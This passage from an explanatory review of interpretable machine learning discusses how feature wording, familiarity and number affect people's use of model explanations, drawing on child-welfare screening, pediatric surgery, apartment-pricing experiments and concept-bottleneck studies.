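where w_j is the feature's weight, x_j is its value for this child and a_j is its average over all children. Suppose having siblings has a weight of 0.5, and 80% of children have them. A child without siblings then gets a contribution of 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.4. The display would put "child has siblings: false" beside a bar for lower risk, and the screener would have to work out that being an only child had lowered the score. The revised display uses statements such as "child does not have siblings".

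The model also used each child's age twice, as a number and as a set of yes-or-no categories such as "less than 1 year old". If the category adds 0.7 to a baby's score and the number subtracts 0.2, the two rows seem to contradict each other. Because contributions add up, the revised display can combine them into one age row with a contribution of 0.5. Screeners also complained that the list was too long. Many of the 461 features had almost no weight, and the revised display shows only the ten largest contributions unless the user asks for more.

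Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues later concluded in *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had made all the features by hand and described them in ordinary English. Features that seemed unrelated to abuse, such as whether the family received food aid, also puzzled screeners.

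This conclusion is based on comments and ratings. The case descriptions were real, but software had generated the feature values, so there were no true outcomes against which to judge the screeners' decisions. The screeners' trust in the model is not a good measure of decision quality either, because their most common reason for trusting it was that its score agreed with their intuition.

### What makes a feature usable

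Zytek and colleagues drew up a list of useful properties from this project and four others, in surgery, computer security, online education and satellite monitoring. The missing birth date illustrates most of these properties.

Suppose the model stores whether the mother's date of birth is missing under the code "M_miss_DOB". Screeners don't know the code, so the feature is not readable. "Mother is missing date of birth: TRUE" is readable, because it uses only familiar words, but people don't talk that way. "The mother's date of birth is missing" is human-worded. It is also understandable, because screeners can reason about the fact it describes. The logarithm of humidity is readable to anyone who knows the words, but it is hard to understand because few people can reason about its value.

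The missing birth date is still not meaningful, because screeners have no reason to believe it is related to the risk of abuse. But it can be predictive, meaning it correlates with the outcome in the data, so developers who choose features only for accuracy would keep it.

The remaining two properties concern where the value came from. The feature is trackable if a screener can open the record with the blank field. It is simulatable if the screener also knows the rule well enough to reproduce the value. For example, the screener would need to know whether a record with only a birth year counts as missing.

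People in different jobs need features with different properties. The screeners trusted how they already made decisions and wanted the model to point out things they had missed, so they needed meaningful features in natural wording. Surgeons and intensive-care doctors usually work from the full record and needed to trace each number back to it. Teachers of online courses preferred broad concepts such as "participation", which combines measurements like hours of video watched and homework attempted, as long as they could see how these concepts were calculated.

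The list comes from experience, and the projects did not measure how much each property improves decisions. Other researchers have not measured this either. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 defined the term, even briefly, and only one measured interpretability by testing users.

### Undoing what the model needed

Developers often have to change features before a model can use them. Many models cannot accept a category such as a place name, and some work better when all the numbers are on a similar scale. Zytek and colleagues argue that developers should reverse many of these changes before showing the features to people. They illustrate the steps with data used to predict the type of tree cover on 30 by 30 metre patches of Roosevelt National Forest in Colorado.

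| Form that suits a model | Form that suits a person | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation of 0.784 | 3,179 metres | Reverse the scaling |
| Elevation between 2,525 and 3,192 metres | "Subalpine" | Use natural categories instead of equal intervals |
| Four yes-or-no columns, one for each wilderness area | "Comanche Peak" | Combine the columns |
| Water 450 metres away horizontally and 56 vertically | 453 metres from water | Combine related numbers |
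| Sunlight indices of 156, 231 and 211 at three times of day | "High" light level | Build a broader concept |

The model's number for elevation is the distance from the average in standard deviations, z = (elevation − 2,959) / 280, so a person can recover the exact elevation as 2,959 + 280z. The broader categories, however, lose information. Patches at 3,179 and 3,123 metres are both subalpine, so a person who sees only the category can't tell why the model gives the two patches different predictions.

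Designers can also mark values that software has filled in. Satellite engineers looking for faults in sensor readings were confused when a display did not distinguish real readings from estimates that filled gaps in the data.

Broad concepts can also hide the contributions of individual features. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that uses race to predict whether a person will commit another crime. A developer could include race in a concept called "socioeconomic factors". If race added 0.6 to someone's score and income subtracted 0.6, the display would show a contribution of zero for the concept. Adding contributions together has this drawback, though it worked well for the two age features because they described the same fact.

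### When the original record is easier to read

Security analysts found engineered features less useful than the raw data. Some malicious software generates a long list of domain names, and the attacker registers one. An infected computer tries the names until it reaches the attacker's machine. A model can detect this from features such as the number of failed requests and how random the names look. But to decide whether an alarm was real, the analysts needed to see which names the computer had requested, and they were used to reading this in the logs. The most useful explanation for them was a selection of the relevant log entries.

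Doctors who care for children after heart surgery had a similar preference. For *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital in China on models that predict complications. The data covered 1,826 operations, with an average of about 413 readings of vital signs, such as pulse, for each. Software reduced each series of readings to features such as its average, standard deviation and trend.

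An average can hide the changes a doctor most wants to know about. A pulse that stays at 120 throughout a four-hour operation has the same average as one that stays at 130 except for half an hour at 50. All six clinicians wanted to check the original records behind the features that interested them, and one estimated that finding those records by hand would take 10 to 20 minutes. They also wanted to know what values were normal, especially for unfamiliar features such as the trend in blood pressure. Cheng and colleagues therefore linked each feature to a plot of the original readings and added the range for similar patients without complications.

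One clinician used the plots to investigate why a two-month-old's average lactate was high, which can mean that the body is short of oxygen. He suspected the heart-lung machine, which had taken over at about 3 pm. The average alone could not show when the problem started, but the plot showed that lactate had begun to rise before the machine took over, and that the baby's pulse had dropped suddenly at about 2:30. He concluded that an emergency at that moment was the more likely cause.

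Features that doctors don't normally use can be worth showing. A clinician with 20 years of experience expected another child to recover without complications, but the model predicted lung problems. A high level of carboxyhaemoglobin, which she knew only as a test for carbon monoxide poisoning, was among the largest contributions to the prediction. She changed her mind about the child and planned to study the measurement further. She would not have seen it if the developers had allowed only features that doctors already considered meaningful. Her change of mind doesn't show that the prediction was right, and she and the other clinician had helped design the system.

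### Two features or eight

These field projects changed many things at once, so they can't show the effect of having fewer features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, isolated it in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a model. The simplest version calculates

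price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Another version used eight features, adding some such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment and, in nearly every case, the same predicted price. Only some participants also saw the model's weights, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

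| Experiment | People | What changed | Result for catching mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse when people saw the weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Worse when people saw the weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate first | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning about unusual apartments | Worse when people saw the weights, unless warned |

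The first two experiments asked participants to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model did best by a wide margin, about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment, judging from the reported test statistics. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw no weights, so showing the weights helped people predict the model only when it had two features.

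Understanding the simple model better did not make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, their final estimates were as far from the model's price as those of people who saw the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Departing from the model made their estimates less accurate, because on average it predicted prices better than they did. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights reported slightly more confidence in the model but did not act on that confidence. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that people rated a modular network's steps as clear but could barely predict its mistakes.

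The third experiment measured the use of advice more directly, as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

A person who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, this weight did not differ significantly between the simplest version and the hidden eight-feature version.

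To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model values it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights could have worked out this flaw, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see them. The reported variances imply a difference between the groups of about $37,000 in the first experiment and $6,700 in the second, where prices were a tenth as high. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

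Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload keeps people who are busy reading numbers from noticing that the apartment is odd. The fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. But that experiment used only the two-feature model, which shows two weights and a constant, and that seems too little information to cause overload. The formula may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor space and away from bedrooms, which it leaves out, and the message would help in that case too.

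In these experiments, cutting the model from eight features to two helped people predict the output of a visible model, but did little to help them use it well. All the features were familiar, so the results do not show what happens when people cannot tell what a feature means. An appraiser might have noticed the bathrooms, but the participants were not property experts.

### How many concepts people can use

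Explanations of image models often contain far more than eight features. The bird benchmark CUB normally has 112 concepts, and some methods for labelling neurons use over a thousand. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested smaller numbers on 125 people recruited online. Three groups, each given a different number of concepts, looked at photographs of places and marked which concepts, such as a bed or a sofa, each photograph contained. Software used their answers to calculate a score for each of four possible places. A fourth group received example photographs of each place instead of concepts.

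| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer overall and missed more of the concepts. The time per concept fell from 2.2 to 1.4 seconds, so they may have been rushing. But they predicted the model's answer with barely any change in success, and people using the example photographs did almost as well in less time. The software did the arithmetic for the concept groups, so people did not have to combine 32 weights in their heads.

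Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend limiting explanations to 32 concepts, mainly because of what people said they preferred. Participants saw how accurately explanations of different lengths matched the model and chose the length they liked best. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts received 82% of the choices, and those with 64 received 6%. Developers looking for faults may want longer explanations.

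Other researchers have since treated these figures as more certain than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes 32 concepts as a strict upper bound and eight as the number that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy with eight concepts was only 1.2 percentage points higher than with 32, while individual participants' scores had standard deviations of more than 20 points.

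*CoAX* (2026) simulated how people reason from explanations and found no consistent relation between how many features the simulated users attended to and how often they were right. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) calls for experiments that measure how explanation size affects performance and response time for tabular data. Until such results exist, Miller's estimate of about seven items, which comes from memory research, remains a rough guide.

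Even when people can follow the concepts, they may not use them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave concept bottleneck models to 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 people playing blackjack. Only seven of the dermatology group changed any concept scores, as did only 23 of the 52 players who could. The players made 243 changes, 29 of which altered the model's suggested move. Concept explanations made people agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the added trust was misplaced. The blackjack groups had only 13 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

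### Few features and familiar ones

A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), kept the number of concepts at six but changed what they described. It tested 705 people on two tasks. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, a familiar task for most people. Some of the email concepts, such as "operational tone", were open to interpretation. The other group had the unfamiliar task of telling apart two species of sparrow, but used concepts that anyone can look for, such as "striped chest". The model was right on 80% of the examples in both tasks.

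| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the model's concepts along with its answer produced only small gains, and none of the overall differences between the three kinds of help was significant. The concepts did help in one case, when the model was wrong about an email. People who could see the concepts but not change them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

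People found the clearer concepts easier to correct. With birds, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%. People who changed at least one bird concept reached 86% accuracy, significantly above the 79% for those who saw only the model's answer. They may already have been more careful, although those who changed concepts in the email task had no similar advantage. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

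People made corrections more selectively in the bird task than in the email task. Both tasks used six concepts, so the number of concepts cannot explain the difference. Clearer concepts are a plausible reason, but the tasks also differed in familiarity, and the researchers chose bird photographs in which every concept was visible. A feature can be easy to use even when the task is new, since people who have never heard of a Savannah sparrow can still see a striped chest.

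The evidence on the number of features is therefore better controlled than the evidence on their familiarity. In the apartment experiments, fewer features made a visible model easier to predict but had little effect on how closely people followed it. In the photograph study, people got through shorter lists of concepts faster and missed fewer concepts, but they predicted the model's answer about equally well whatever the length. The evidence on familiarity comes mostly from interviews and observation, where people complained more often about unfamiliar features than about too many. Screeners objected to both the length of the list and features that made no sense, and the revised display addressed both. In the surgical team's plots, doctors preferred a pulse curve to an average even though the curve contains far more numbers, which is the clearest sign that familiarity and number can matter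 separately.

That supports Mann and colleagues' concern about foreign representations more than Søgaard's emphasis on size, at least for people who have to judge a single case. A direct test would vary both size and familiarity in the same task. Researchers could give people an apartment pricing model with two or eight inputs, and describe those inputs either as familiar features, such as bathrooms and floor space, or as unfamiliar combinations that produce the same prices.
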